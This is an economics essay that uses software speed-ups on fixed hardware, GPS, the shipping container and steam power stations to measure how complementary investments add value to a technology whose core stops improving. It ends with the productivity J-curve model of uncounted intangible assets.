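Computing allows the cleanest test of what complements add to a fixed core, because a computer owner can run an old program and a newer one on the same machine. The machine's performance is exactly constant, so any difference in speed comes from the software, and the machine's price and the number in use do not affect the result. A factory owner who had rebuilt could not restore the old layout for a day to make this comparison. The best measurements come from planning and scheduling software, where better programs alone made the same computer about 50 times as fast over twenty years.

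### One calculation in nine versions

In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) rewrote a single program step by step for one computer. The program multiplies two matrices, or tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. The times below come from co-author Schardl's (2023) lecture *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*.

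| Version | Running time (seconds) | Speed-up over the version before | Share of the computer's peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 0.014% |
| C, with the loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 0.09% |
| Compiler set to optimize | 55 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| Work shared among the processor cores | 3.0 | 18 | 5.4% |
| Work divided into small blocks | 1.3 | 2.3 | 13% |
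| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 23% |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 42% |

The running time on the same computer fell from nearly six hours to less than half a second, a speed-up of about 53,000 times. (The published article has slightly different figures, and Mytton, in *Paper notes*, gives the article's total speed-up as 62,806.) Python is slow because it interprets each instruction while the program runs, whereas a C compiler translates the whole program in advance. Changing the order of the loops lets the processor read numbers in the order they are stored in memory. Small blocks of data fit into the processor's fastest memory, and a vector instruction handles several numbers at once.

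The last version runs at 42% of the computer's peak speed, so no program that does the same additions and multiplications can be more than 2.4 times as fast. Mathematicians know methods that need fewer steps, but Sherry and Thompson (2021) point out in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* that the most advanced of these have such large overheads that nobody seems to have used them.

The figure of 53,000 depends heavily on the starting point. A programmer who began with optimized C would gain a factor of 140. Someone who already used Intel's library, which takes about 0.30 seconds once warmed up, would gain less than a factor of two.

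Most software runs far more slowly than its computer would allow. According to Mytton's notes on the article, steady improvement in chips let programmers choose languages that are quick to write in but slow to run. Programmers could recover some of the lost speed without inventing anything, and they would have more reason to do so if hardware stopped improving.

A better core can also make tuning done for the old one obsolete. Schardl ran similar programs on a newer computer with about 5.5 times the peak speed of the older one. The version that relied on the compiler's vector instructions reached 3.4% of the new peak and took 0.88 seconds, longer than on the older machine. A version rewritten by hand for the new computer took 0.052 seconds. Programmers have to do this tuning only once if the core stays the same.

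### New solvers on a 1999 computer

Matrix multiplication is one small task, and programmers rewrote it with methods they already had. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested two decades of new methods for solving satisfiability (SAT) problems. Solving a SAT problem means determining whether some choice of true and false values can meet a long list of logical conditions all at once. Engineers use programs called solvers for this when they check chip designs, for example.

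Fichte and his co-authors collected three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They ran all six on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and on a server from 2019, allowing fifteen minutes for each of 200 test problems. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
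| Old solvers, counting every problem that at least one solved | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, counting every problem that at least one solved | 124 | 198 |

On the 1999 computer, the newer software raised the average from 53 to 94, a gain of 78%. Running the old software on the newer hardware raised it to only 80. Fichte and colleagues concluded that software had mattered at least as much as hardware, though the two made an equal difference when they counted every problem that at least one solver in a group could solve.

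The comparison also tests a central assumption of the economic theory, that a better core raises the return to its complements. The new solvers added 41 problems on the old computer and 111 on the new one, or 37 and 74 by the other count. The new software therefore added between a third and a half as much on the fixed core as on a core that had improved for twenty years. These fractions are rough, because the problems differ in difficulty and the new solvers on the new computer had solved nearly all of them.

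Some complements were useless until the hardware improved. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written solvers that represent the methods of different periods, in a uniform style and without hardware-specific optimizations. On the 1999 computer, his solver for the main method of the early 1990s solved 6 problems. His solver for the next method, which learns from each dead end to avoid repeating it, solved 31. Fichte and colleagues then added a preprocessor, a program that simplifies a problem before the solver starts. With the older method, the preprocessor did not help the 1999 computer, which solved 4 problems with it, but on the 2019 computer it raised the number solved from 4 to 45.

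The newest software did not perform best on the old computer. MapleSat, which won a solver competition in 2019, solved the most problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, four more than a solver from 1996. The 2013 version of another solver, Lingeling, solved 87 problems on the old computer, while the 2019 version solved 70. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation but suspected that developers had tuned these programs for modern hardware. If so, the test understates what two decades of software development aimed at the 1999 computer would have achieved.

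The choice of problems probably has the opposite effect and favours the newer solvers. The problems came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often used them to tune their solvers.

### Twenty years of planning software

Airlines, factories and power companies use linear programming to find the cheapest or most profitable plan within a set of limits, such as the hours each machine can run. Mixed-integer programming problems are much harder to solve because some of the quantities, such as the number of aircraft assigned to a route, must be whole numbers.

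Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on the same modern desktop computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. Software had become about nine times as fast for linear programming (12% a year) and about 50 times as fast for mixed-integer programming (22% a year). Over the same period, hardware became about 20 times as fast for this kind of work.

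The test ran both the old and new solvers on the newer computer, where the new solvers could divide their work into eight parallel threads while the old ones mostly used only one. The part of the gain that came from parallel threads would not have appeared on a single-core computer from 2001.

The averages cover only problems that both the old and the new solvers could solve within a day. In a standard collection of 240 mixed-integer problems, there were 149 that no old solver could solve in 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new solvers typically needed less than two minutes for these. Faster hardware would have helped the old solvers little. Across all the mixed-integer problems in the study, only 14 took them between two and 24 hours, so a computer twelve times as fast would have added only those 14 to the ones they solved within two hours.

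Koch and colleagues also found that improvements in software and hardware now reinforce each other less than they once did. A mixed-integer solver searches a branching tree of cases. Most new methods shrink the tree, while most new hardware lets the solver explore more branches at once, which helps little when few branches are left. The old solvers solved two problems without branching, and the new ones solved 25. Better software here partly replaces better hardware, unlike in SAT solving, so users of planning software would presumably lose less if hardware stopped improving.

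### How unevenly algorithms improve

Planning software and SAT solvers have attracted unusually large research efforts, with commercial rivals developing planning software and regular competitions for SAT solvers. To find out what progress was typical, Sherry and Thompson assembled 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. A family is all the known methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They measured progress by how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of the problem.

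An old computer with little memory can run some better methods perfectly well but gains less from them, because their advantage grows with the size of the problem and the computer can handle only fairly small ones. Suppose one method needs n² steps for a list of n items and a better one needs n × log₂ n. For a thousand items, the better method takes about 10,000 steps instead of a million, so it is about 100 times as fast. For a million items, it is about 50,000 times as fast.

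About half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone found a way to avoid exponential growth in the number of steps. The table shows how much the results depend on problem size.

| Size of the problem | Median improvement a year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
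| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Sherry and Thompson calculated these results from the number of steps in the worst case, without timing any programs. The results hardly changed when they counted the steps in more detail for the families where they could.

An earlier report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. It describes progress as fairly smooth from year to year, whereas Sherry and Thompson found large and infrequent jumps. Both can be right, because even if an individual algorithm improves only once, a solver combines many algorithms, and averaging its performance over hundreds of problems smooths out the jumps.

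How much a computer with fixed performance gains from future software depends a good deal on what it is used for. An owner who schedules aircraft can expect years of improvement, but one whose main task falls in the half of algorithm families that have barely improved may gain only from better programming of the existing method.

### Problems with the benchmarks

The measured speed-up also depends on the time limit and on how the tester counts problems that a solver fails to finish. Koch and colleagues showed this with their own data. If a tester stops every solver after an hour and counts each failure as one hour, the new software appears 37 times as fast as the old. With a limit of 24 hours, it appears 335 times as fast. With that limit and each failure counted as a hundred times the limit, it appears 8,125 times as fast. They preferred to report the factor of 50 for problems that both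 generations could solve and to count the newly solvable problems separately.

Much larger numbers are in circulation. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that mixed-integer software became 780,000 times as fast between 1991 and 2015, without any help from hardware. That would be 76% a year, more than three times the rate that Koch and colleagues found for a period that overlaps by more than half. Some of the difference may be real, if progress was fastest in the 1990s, but the source of such figures matters too. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes another long series, which showed 21 years of steady gains on fixed hardware, and warns that the analyst was the chief executive of Gurobi, a company that sells solvers. (It adds that a cap on running time probably flattered the older solvers, so the bias did not all run one way.)

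Sellers also choose the problems on which they test their software. Mittelmann (2019) recounts in *Benchmarking Optimization Software* that Gurobi advertised at a 2018 conference that its solver was 2.69 times as fast as one rival and 5.51 times as fast as another. Gurobi had based the claim on 99 problems selected from a set of 240, and it apologized before the conference was over. In a 2026 update of the same talk, Mittelmann describes a solver called OptVerse that had come first on those 240 problems. When he shuffled the rows and columns again, which leaves a problem mathematically the same, OptVerse took 1.72 times as long as the leader. OptVerse may have been tuned to the familiar versions of the problems, or the leading solver may have improved in the meantime.

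The gains are still real. A solver that takes two minutes to finish a problem its predecessors could not finish in a day is better by any reasonable measure. But a factor such as 50 applies to the problems chosen for the test, and a company with other problems could see a much larger or smaller gain.

### When all the hardware stands still

Running a new program on an old computer does not reproduce a world in which hardware stopped improving, because the people who wrote the 2019 solvers had twenty more years of faster machines to work on. The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of them hard to explore on the computers of the day. Better hardware would then allow researchers to find better software. If hardware had stopped improving everywhere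 in 1999, some of the methods that ran well on the Pentium III twenty years later might not have existed.

Nobody has measured how large this effect is. It would matter least for methods that someone can work out on paper, such as arranging a search tree so that lookups take as few steps as possible, an example from Sherry and Thompson. The obvious method needs an exponential number of steps. Two papers in 1971 cut the number first to the cube of the problem's size and then to little more than the size itself, on the computers of the time. The effect would matter most for solvers, whose developers test one small change after another on hundreds of problems. If computer performance were fixed, they could still run more tests by buying more computers, so also freezing the number of machines would slow them much more than freezing performance alone.

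This bias makes the tests overstate what software would have added if hardware had stayed fixed. Tuning new programs for new machines has the opposite effect. In the SAT test, that effect was clearly large for some solvers, but there is no way to tell which bias is larger overall.

### Speed and economic value

A faster program is worth more only if someone was waiting for the result or could not get it before. Suppose a delivery company has six hours each night to plan its routes. A program that cuts the planning from four hours to five minutes is 48 times as fast but saves little more than electricity. Now suppose the old program could not plan all the vans together, and the new one can. If the better routes save 5% of a $2 million annual fuel bill, the program is worth $100,000 a year, and another tenfold speed-up would add almost nothing.

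The value of software around a fixed core therefore tends to rise in steps, when a useful problem first becomes solvable. Koch and colleagues report that this step almost always comes from better algorithms, and that once a problem is easy, further speed-ups come mostly from hardware. Those later speed-ups raise the total speed-up but do little for most users. Converting 22% a year into an economic growth rate would be a mistake, because all of information technology together, with hardware improving much faster than that, never added two percentage points a year to American productivity growth in the standard accounts.

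Many improvements never reach users. Mytton wonders what share of published algorithms end up in the programs most people write. The share is probably high for planning software, where a company can buy the latest solver, and low for ordinary business software, where somebody would have to rewrite the program.

### Do the gains taper off?

The gains from new software on old hardware taper off in most of these cases, but at very different speeds. Gains from tuning a program for a particular machine taper off soonest, because the program can't exceed the machine's peak speed. In the matrix example, the first eight steps achieved nearly all of the possible gain, and a skilled programmer could probably complete them within weeks.

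Gains from better algorithms last longer, though they may also slow. Koch and colleagues list earlier studies of CPLEX, one of the main commercial solvers, which became about 12 times as fast on mixed-integer problems between its 1997 and 2002 versions and another 4.7 times as fast by 2012. These figures suggest that annual gains fell from roughly 64% to 17%, but the studies used different problems and time limits. Gurobi (2017), which sells solvers, acknowledged to its audience that linear programming algorithms had made little progress since 2004. Koch and colleagues still measured a ninefold gain in linear programming over two decades, but they found little new theory behind it and credit much of it to more careful programming and parallel computing.

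Most of the measured progress in SAT solving came between 2003 and 2008. On the 2019 computer, the best solver from 2003 solved 93 of the 200 problems, one from 2008 solved 178, and the best from 2019 solved 195. The last gain is small partly because so few problems were left. That limit did not affect the results on the 1999 computer, where the 2008 solver solved 84 problems and the best solver, from 2016, solved 106.

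In their study of 113 algorithm families, Sherry and Thompson found that researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. Some algorithms had already been proven optimal, so no later discovery could beat them. In other families, the easy ideas may have run out, or researchers may have turned to approximate methods, which the study left out. Leiserson and colleagues likewise expect gains from software in general to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and subject to diminishing returns.

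Mixed-integer programming is the best evidence that gains from new software on old hardware do not end early. Its solvers were still improving with every release after thirty years of commercial competition, even though each new idea helped a smaller share of problems than the last. Progress has continued since, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes part of it to graphics processors, which now speed up linear programming. Those processors are a new core, so someone who had to keep the old computer would not get that part of the progress.

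## Technologies fixed by a standard or by physical limits

Running new software on an old computer keeps that machine's hardware fixed while everyone else's improves. A few technologies have had a core that stayed the same, or nearly so, for all of their users at once. The US government fixed the civilian signal of its navigation satellites, an international body fixed the size of the shipping container, and steam power stations reached the limits of heat and steel. Only the core's performance stopped changing in these cases, while prices, the number of units in use and much of the surrounding technology continued to change.

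### A navigation signal that hardly changed

The Global Positioning System (GPS) consists of about 30 American satellites, which carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time and their own position. A receiver compares messages from at least four satellites because it has to solve for four unknowns: its longitude, latitude, altitude and clock error. The system became fully operational in 1995.

Until 2000 the US government deliberately degraded the GPS signal that civilians received, a practice called selective availability. President Clinton ended it and promised civilians up to ten times the accuracy in his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000). According to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000), accuracy improved from within 100 metres to within 12. Nearly two decades later the basic service was accurate to about 8 metres, according to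 *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O’Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019). The signal therefore improved a great deal in one night and only modestly afterwards. The core was nearly fixed from then on, although newer satellites added a second civilian signal from 2005 and a third from 2010, ground stations broadcast corrections, and Russia, Europe and China built their own systems.

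The receiver belongs to the core of GPS for the same reason that the boiler belongs to the core of steam power, since nobody can find a position without one. Receivers became far cheaper. A high-quality one for a telephone network cost about $10,000 in the 1990s, while the chip in a phone cost less than $5 in 2007. These are very different products, but their prices give an idea of who could afford GPS at each date. After 2000, then, the core's accuracy changed little while its price to users fell steeply.

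GPS use has grown greatly since 2000. A White House fact sheet from that year, *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)*, counted just over 4 million users worldwide and forecast that the market would double within three years, from $8 billion to $16 billion. By 2024, about 5.8 billion devices could use satellite navigation of any kind, according to New Space Economy's *What Does the EU Space Market Report 2026 Reveal About the Downstream* (2026). The European Union's space agency, EUSPA, puts that year's revenue at €300 billion and forecasts €580 billion for 2034, with services growing faster than devices. These later figures cover all satellite navigation systems, so they overstate the growth of GPS itself, but not by enough to change the conclusion that it grew greatly.

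### What GPS has been worth

O'Connor and his co-authors at RTI International, a research institute, estimated that GPS was worth about $1.4 trillion to the American private sector between 1984 and 2017. Their range is $903 billion to $1.8 trillion, and they advise treating the total as a rough order of magnitude. About 90% of that value came after the start of 2010, at least fifteen years after the system was complete. The journal version, O'Connor (2025), *The Economic Benefits of Global Positioning Systems (GPS)*, covers the same years.

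The researchers interviewed nearly 200 experts, polled surveyors and smartphone users, and asked what each industry would have done without GPS. They assumed that most industries would have used Loran-C, a land-based radio system built for ships, and that the government would have extended it. Where Loran would have been good enough, they counted no benefit from GPS. By this measure, finance and shipping gained almost nothing. However, the government has since switched Loran off, so a month without GPS today would cost the maritime industries about $10 billion.

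Three uses account for 91% of the total. The table gives their estimated benefits in selected years.

| Year | Users of phone location services (millions) | Phone location services ($ billion) | Vehicle fleets ($ billion) | 4G mobile networks ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | – | – | 3.5 | – |
| 2007 | 9 | 1.6 | 10.5 | – |
| 2010 | 50 | 9.1 | 16.0 | 0.8 |
| 2013 | 126 | 23.0 | 27.6 | 62.0 |
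| 2017 | 226 | 41.2 | 50.4 | 201.3 |

The study asked people in 2018 the most they would pay to avoid losing phone services such as maps for a month. The average was $13.17, or $158 a year, and the study multiplied this by the number of users in each year back to 2007. The number of users grew 25-fold over the decade, so the estimated benefit did too. Only N changes in the formula V = N × u × v, so all the estimated growth comes from diffusion. Phone maps surely became more useful over those ten years, but this method can't measure that improvement.

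The survey also asked a separate group for the smallest payment they would accept to give up the services for a month. Their average was $151, more than eleven times as much. Using that figure would have raised the estimated total benefit to users from $187 billion to about $2.1 trillion. Economists often find such gaps, and O'Connor and colleagues chose the lower number to be cautious.

The fleet estimates also depend mainly on how many vehicles have GPS equipment. Experts judged that companies save 5 to 10% of drivers' working hours by using GPS to track and route their vehicles, and the number of equipped vehicles kept rising. The yearly benefit was still growing by 17% in 2017, when fewer than half of commercial vehicles had the equipment. Phone services had less room to spread, since about 69% of Americans already used them.

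Mobile networks account for half of the $1.4 trillion, but the estimate for them is by far the weakest of the three. Network operators use GPS to keep their base stations synchronized. The study assumes that 4G would not have existed without GPS. It therefore attributes every increase in mobile speeds since 2009 to GPS, and values those increases at what households would pay for faster home broadband. A second method, based on what phone companies paid for radio frequencies, gives $81 billion instead of $686 billion. Using that figure would cut the total for all industries to about $750 billion, below the bottom of the study's own range.

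Even $81 billion may be too high. Most of the telecom experts whom O'Connor and colleagues interviewed thought the industry would have advanced at a similar pace with some other source of precise time. One candidate was eLoran, an upgrade of Loran that the government had tested. By the study's figures, eLoran would have kept time to within 10 to 50 nanoseconds, which is at least twenty times more precise than the roughly one microsecond that 4G networks need. O'Connor and colleagues leave eLoran out because they doubt the government would have paid for it. Hundreds of billions of dollars in estimated benefits therefore depend on a guess about federal spending in a world without GPS.

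Even excluding mobile networks, most of the gains came late, with 84% of the benefits in the other two large uses coming in 2010 or later. O'Connor and colleagues attribute the delay to the wait for small, powerful devices and good wireless service. Smartphones are complements to GPS, but they are also products of computing, which was improving very fast. GPS is therefore good evidence that a technology with a nearly fixed core and a falling price can gain value for two decades, but it gives little reason to think this would have happened if processors had also stopped improving in 1995.

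### A box of standard size

The shipping container is a better example of a core that stayed the same, because people agreed not to change it. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) traces its history from 1956, when the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. For some years each shipping line used whatever size suited its cargo. In 1961 the US Federal Maritime Board set a width and height of 8 feet and lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet. The International Standards Organization adopted those lengths in 1964, along with a few smaller sizes that the Europeans preferred, and added rules for strength and lifting in 1965. International container services began in 1966.

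McLean understood early that the container was of little use without new cranes, ships, ports, trucks and trains. Before containers, dockers moved barrels, sacks and crates by hand, and a ship often spent two thirds of its productive time in port. For a truckload of medicine going from Chicago to Nancy in France, port costs made up nearly half of the total and the ocean crossing only a quarter. Between 1965 and 1970/71, dock workers' output in Britain and Europe rose from 1.7 tons an hour to 30, according to McKinsey. The average ship more than doubled in size, because larger ships were worth building once they no longer sat in port. The journey from Europe to Australia fell from 70 days to 34, and ships on that route loaded at 3 European ports instead of 11.

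Some countries joined the container system by rail. Landlocked Austria opened container terminals on its railways in 1968 and sent goods to ports such as Hamburg and Rotterdam. Engineers also widened the range of cargo by developing refrigerated containers, which could carry food. Refrigeration was technically an improvement to the box, but the dimensions and the cranes stayed the same.

Part of the container's growing value to each user came from diffusion itself, because a container port is worth more when there are more ports to send containers to. Ten ports make 45 possible routes (10 × 9 / 2) and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of ports roughly quadruples the number of routes. The motors in the earlier example did not gain value this way, since a workshop's motor is no more useful when a neighbour has one. For technologies like the container, N and v rise together, and no data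 can fully separate them.

### How much trade the container added

Bernhofen and colleagues looked up the year in which each of 157 countries first handled containers at a port or rail terminal. They treated a pair of countries as containerized once both had done so. They then compared trade growth between containerized pairs with growth between other pairs from 1962 to 1990, over successive periods of mostly five years. The comparison controls for anything that affected all of one country's trade in a given period, such as a recession, and for worldwide changes in demand for a product.

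The table shows the estimated effect on trade in an average product, converted from logarithms. The first three rows give the extra growth within each period, and the last row compounds them.

| Time since both countries adopted containers | 22 industrialized countries | All 157 countries |
|---|---|---|
| First five years | 168% | 271% |
| Next five years | 132% | 100% |
| Next five years | 115% | 35% |
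| Total after fifteen years | 1,240% | 900% |

Among rich countries, trade was still growing unusually fast ten to fifteen years after adoption. This effect faded much sooner when the sample included developing countries. Bernhofen and colleagues suggest that those countries lacked the factories or the inland roads and railways to make full use of their new ports.

In Britain, containers carried about 20% of the trade suited to them in 1967 and 80% by 1973, after which the share hardly changed. If containers were still increasing trade a decade after adoption, the later gains probably came from something other than wider use of containers. Firms may have been reorganizing their supply chains around cheap and predictable shipping, as transport experts have long argued.

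The totals are clearly too large to be the container's contribution to the growth in world trade, though. World trade grew about sevenfold from all causes between the early 1960s and 1990, while a 1,240% increase is more than thirteenfold. Both figures can be right because the estimate gives equal weight to each product traded between two countries, whatever its value. The median trade flow was worth only $78,000, and small flows can multiply easily.

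It is also uncertain how much of the growth in trade containers caused. In the full sample, trade between pairs of countries was already growing faster than average before they adopted containers, so some countries probably built container ports because their trade was booming. For rich countries, the main version of the analysis found no clear sign of this earlier growth, but some variants did. Bernhofen and colleagues advise caution in treating these figures as the effect of the container.

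The economists therefore also compared trade in products that fit in containers with trade in products that don't, such as heavy machinery. They sorted the products using lists that a society of German engineers had made in 1968. Among rich countries that had adopted containers, trade in suitable products grew 17% more than trade in unsuitable ones during the first five years, with no measurable difference after that. When the economists corrected the lists using American shipping records from 2003, the largest estimate rose to 85% over ten years.

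The second method gives stronger evidence of cause, because a general trade boom would raise both groups of products. It probably underestimates the total effect, since a less congested port also helps ships that carry machinery. The true effect could be anywhere between 17% and 1,240%. The gains lasted five to ten years by one method and at least fifteen by the other.

### Why a settled core attracts investment

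Agreement on the container's size seems to have encouraged investment. Leasing companies expanded their fleets once they knew their boxes would fit any ship or train, so shippers could rent containers instead of buying them. This fits the theory that firms have less reason to put off complementary investments once the core stops changing.

GPS offers some support for the same idea. O'Connor and colleagues observe that inventors could build on a signal whose quality they already knew. Civilian users had worried that the government might degrade the signal again. *Selective Availability*, a page on the US government's GPS website, explains that the 2007 decision to build future satellites without the ability to do so removed this uncertainty.

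An unchanging core apparently attracts complements only if people expect to be able to keep using it. Loran-C covered the entire continental United States by 1990 and was accurate enough for the telephone networks of the time. By 1994, however, the government's commitment to keeping it running was in question, and phone companies put more of their money into equipment that relied on GPS.

### Steam power stations after the 1960s

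The thermal efficiency of a power station is the share of the fuel's heat that it turns into electricity. Physics sets a maximum for any engine that runs on heat:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

where T(hot) is the temperature of the steam and T(cold) that of the cooling water, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 540°C and cooling at 30°C, the maximum is 1 − 303/813, or about 63%. Heating the steam to 600°C raises it only to about 65%, and the boiler and turbine then need more expensive alloys. Real power stations fall well short of the maximum, but they face the same diminishing return to hotter steam.

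American power stations stopped improving in the 1960s. *Forward into the Past* (1992), which covers nearly all the country's fossil-fuelled generating capacity from 1948 to 1987, finds that fuel efficiency and output per worker rose rapidly until the late 1960s and then fell. It describes the industry as a main cause of the slowdown in American productivity growth. In *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry*, the historian Richard Hirsh argues that the technology stalled after decades of steady improvement, and that most managers failed to recognize this or did not want to. According to a synopsis from the bookseller Blackwell's, the stall left them unable to offset the economic shocks of the 1970s. Buscalibre's synopsis links the industry's neglect of the problem to the pressure for deregulation in the 1980s.

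For the companies that ran the core, then, the gains stopped when the core did. Decades of experience in managing a conventional technology did not help them find new gains elsewhere, and Hirsh thinks that it set the stage for their decline. (Higher fuel prices and new environmental rules came at about the same time, so the technology can't take all the blame.)

A kilowatt-hour was just as useful after power stations stopped becoming more efficient, and people kept finding uses for it. American demand for electricity grew for roughly four more decades, though more and more slowly. It had been flat for about five years when an undated blog post, *Energy efficiency is disrupting the traditional electric utility business model in the US*, reviewed the figures. The post's explanations include energy-saving policies, a shift towards industries that use less energy, and the movement of some factories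 abroad.

Electricity could still gain value while demand was flat. A more efficient lamp gives the same light for less power, which lowers consumption but makes each kilowatt-hour more valuable. Electricity also made possible the computers that contributed so much to American productivity in the late 1990s, about thirty years after power stations stopped becoming more efficient. Economists credit none of that gain to electricity in their growth accounts, and crediting all of it would be unreasonable, since most of it came from better processors.

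Nobody seems to have estimated how much value electricity gained from new uses after the 1960s. The gain must have been large, and it did not depend on better steam plants. But generation did improve again later, when gas turbines offered a more efficient way to make power. As with GPS, the most valuable new use also relied on a different technology whose core was improving quickly.

### Are these cases typical?

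These three may not all be general-purpose technologies. Electricity plainly is one. GPS arguably is too, since 14 of the 16 industries that the US government considers critical infrastructure use it, and it has led to inventions from guided tractors to dating apps. The container is more doubtful because, although it affects the trade of nearly every manufacturing industry, it does only one job and its dimensions were never supposed to improve. Yet it is the only one of the three with a statistical comparison between adopters and others, so the best-measured case is the least like steam, electricity or computing. A technology with more varied uses might gain value for longer, since inventors have more places to look for complements, but evidence from the container cannot show whether it would.

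Selection bias is a more serious problem. Historians and economists study the container and GPS because they succeeded. Suppose ten technologies stall in the same decade, and over the next twenty years two become ten times as valuable while the other eight gain 10%. The average technology becomes nearly three times as valuable, but the typical one gains only 10%. Anyone who remembers only the two successes will expect a stalled technology to become ten times as valuable.

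The obvious remedy is to look for technologies whose core stopped improving and whose value stopped growing soon after. Two possible examples from the history of GPS are Transit and Loran-C. Transit, the US Navy's first satellite navigation system, could at first locate a ship to within about 926 metres, and eventually to within 185, but it never measured altitude. The government closed it in 1996 and turned off Loran-C in the following decade. But both lost their value because a better core replaced them, not because their users had run out of ideas. A technology whose rivals had also stopped improving would not risk being replaced in this way. The steam-electric industry is a closer match, but there the gains ended for producers and continued for customers.

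Comparing industries that use the same famously successful technology reduces the bias a little, because it includes those that gained little from it. Across the ten industries that O'Connor and colleagues report on, the average gain from GPS over the whole period was about $135 billion, but the median was only about $31 billion. Farming, often cited as a showcase for satellite guidance, gained less than $6 billion. Even these figures are probably too high for a typical industry, since the study mostly chose industries that needed the precision of GPS.

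## Intangible investment and the productivity J-curve

Many of the complements described so far were changes in how people worked, such as a better layout for a cotton mill or a supply chain built around containers. National accounts mostly miss the assets such changes create, and Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson built their model of the productivity J-curve on this gap. They assume, on evidence from stock prices, that American firms built about nine dollars' worth of uncounted assets for every dollar spent on computers and software. Stock prices also reflect monopoly and speculation, so the true ratio could be much lower.

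### A firm that redesigns its work

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, 20 of them stop making goods and design a better way of working. The new process is worth $4 million, the value of the goods the firm gave up to design it, and it never wears out. From the third year, it earns a normal return of 10%, or $400,000 in extra goods a year.

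| Year | Goods ($ million) | Uncounted investment ($ million) | Uncounted input ($ million) | Official productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 104 | 100 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 104 | 100 |

Official productivity is goods divided by the cost of labour ($10 million a year), with year 0 set at 100. True productivity also includes the new process, which counts as output while workers build it and as an input once the firm uses it.

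The official figures show productivity falling 20%, then rising 30%, then staying flat, although the firm was equally productive throughout. The extra goods from year 3 are real, but they are the return on what the firm invested in years 1 and 2. If the process had earned more than a normal return, true productivity would have risen too.

### The equation

Brynjolfsson and colleagues correct the official growth rate of total factor productivity, g, in two steps. They add the growth of uncounted investment, weighted by its size relative to official output. They then subtract the growth of the uncounted assets that firms already use. Both steps have the same weight, because all output is somebody's income and the model treats the income from uncounted output as a return to capital. For one type of equipment, such as computers, the result is

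g* − g = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

where g* is the true growth of total factor productivity. I is the number of computers that firms buy in a year and z is the price of one, so zI/Y is spending on computers as a share of official output, Y. λ is what a computer is worth once it is in use, including the training and new processes that go with it. λ/z − 1 is therefore the uncounted value that comes with each dollar of computers. The last bracket is the growth of investment in computers, g_I, minus the growth of the capital stock, g_K. (The model assumes that uncounted investment grows in step with spending on computers, and uncounted assets in step with other capital.)

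Suppose firms spend 1% of output on computers and each dollar comes with $9 of uncounted assets, so the first two terms multiply to 0.09. If investment in computers grows by 20% a year and capital by 3%, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.09 × 17, or about 1.5 percentage points a year. If investment growth slows to 3%, the error disappears, even though firms still build as many uncounted assets per computer as before. If investment stops growing, official figures overstate productivity growth by about 0.3 points.

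Uncounted investment can be large without distorting the growth figures, as with research and development (R&D). Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that each dollar of R&D spending comes with one or two dollars of uncounted assets. But companies have spent steadily on R&D for decades, so the uncounted output and inputs nearly cancel out.

### Estimating uncounted assets from stock prices

Investors pay for anything they expect to bring in income, even if it isn't in a company's accounts. In the model, a company's market value is the sum of its assets, each valued at its own λ. Suppose two companies each have $100 million of ordinary assets, and the second also has $5 million of computers. If investors value the first at $100 million and the second at $150 million, the computers are associated with $50 million of extra market value. λ/z is then 10, and $45 million of the second company's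 assets are missing from its accounts.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how market value varied with assets and with research and development, using about 665,000 records of American public companies from 1961 to 2017. A dollar of ordinary assets was associated with $1.00 to $1.02 of market value, as the theory predicts for assets without hidden complements. A dollar of research and development was associated with $1.85 to $2.98, depending on what else they controlled for.

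"The Productivity J-Curve" has no company-level figures for computers and software, so it relies on a 2002 estimate by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang. They found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. The paper rounds this down to $10 for both hardware and software.

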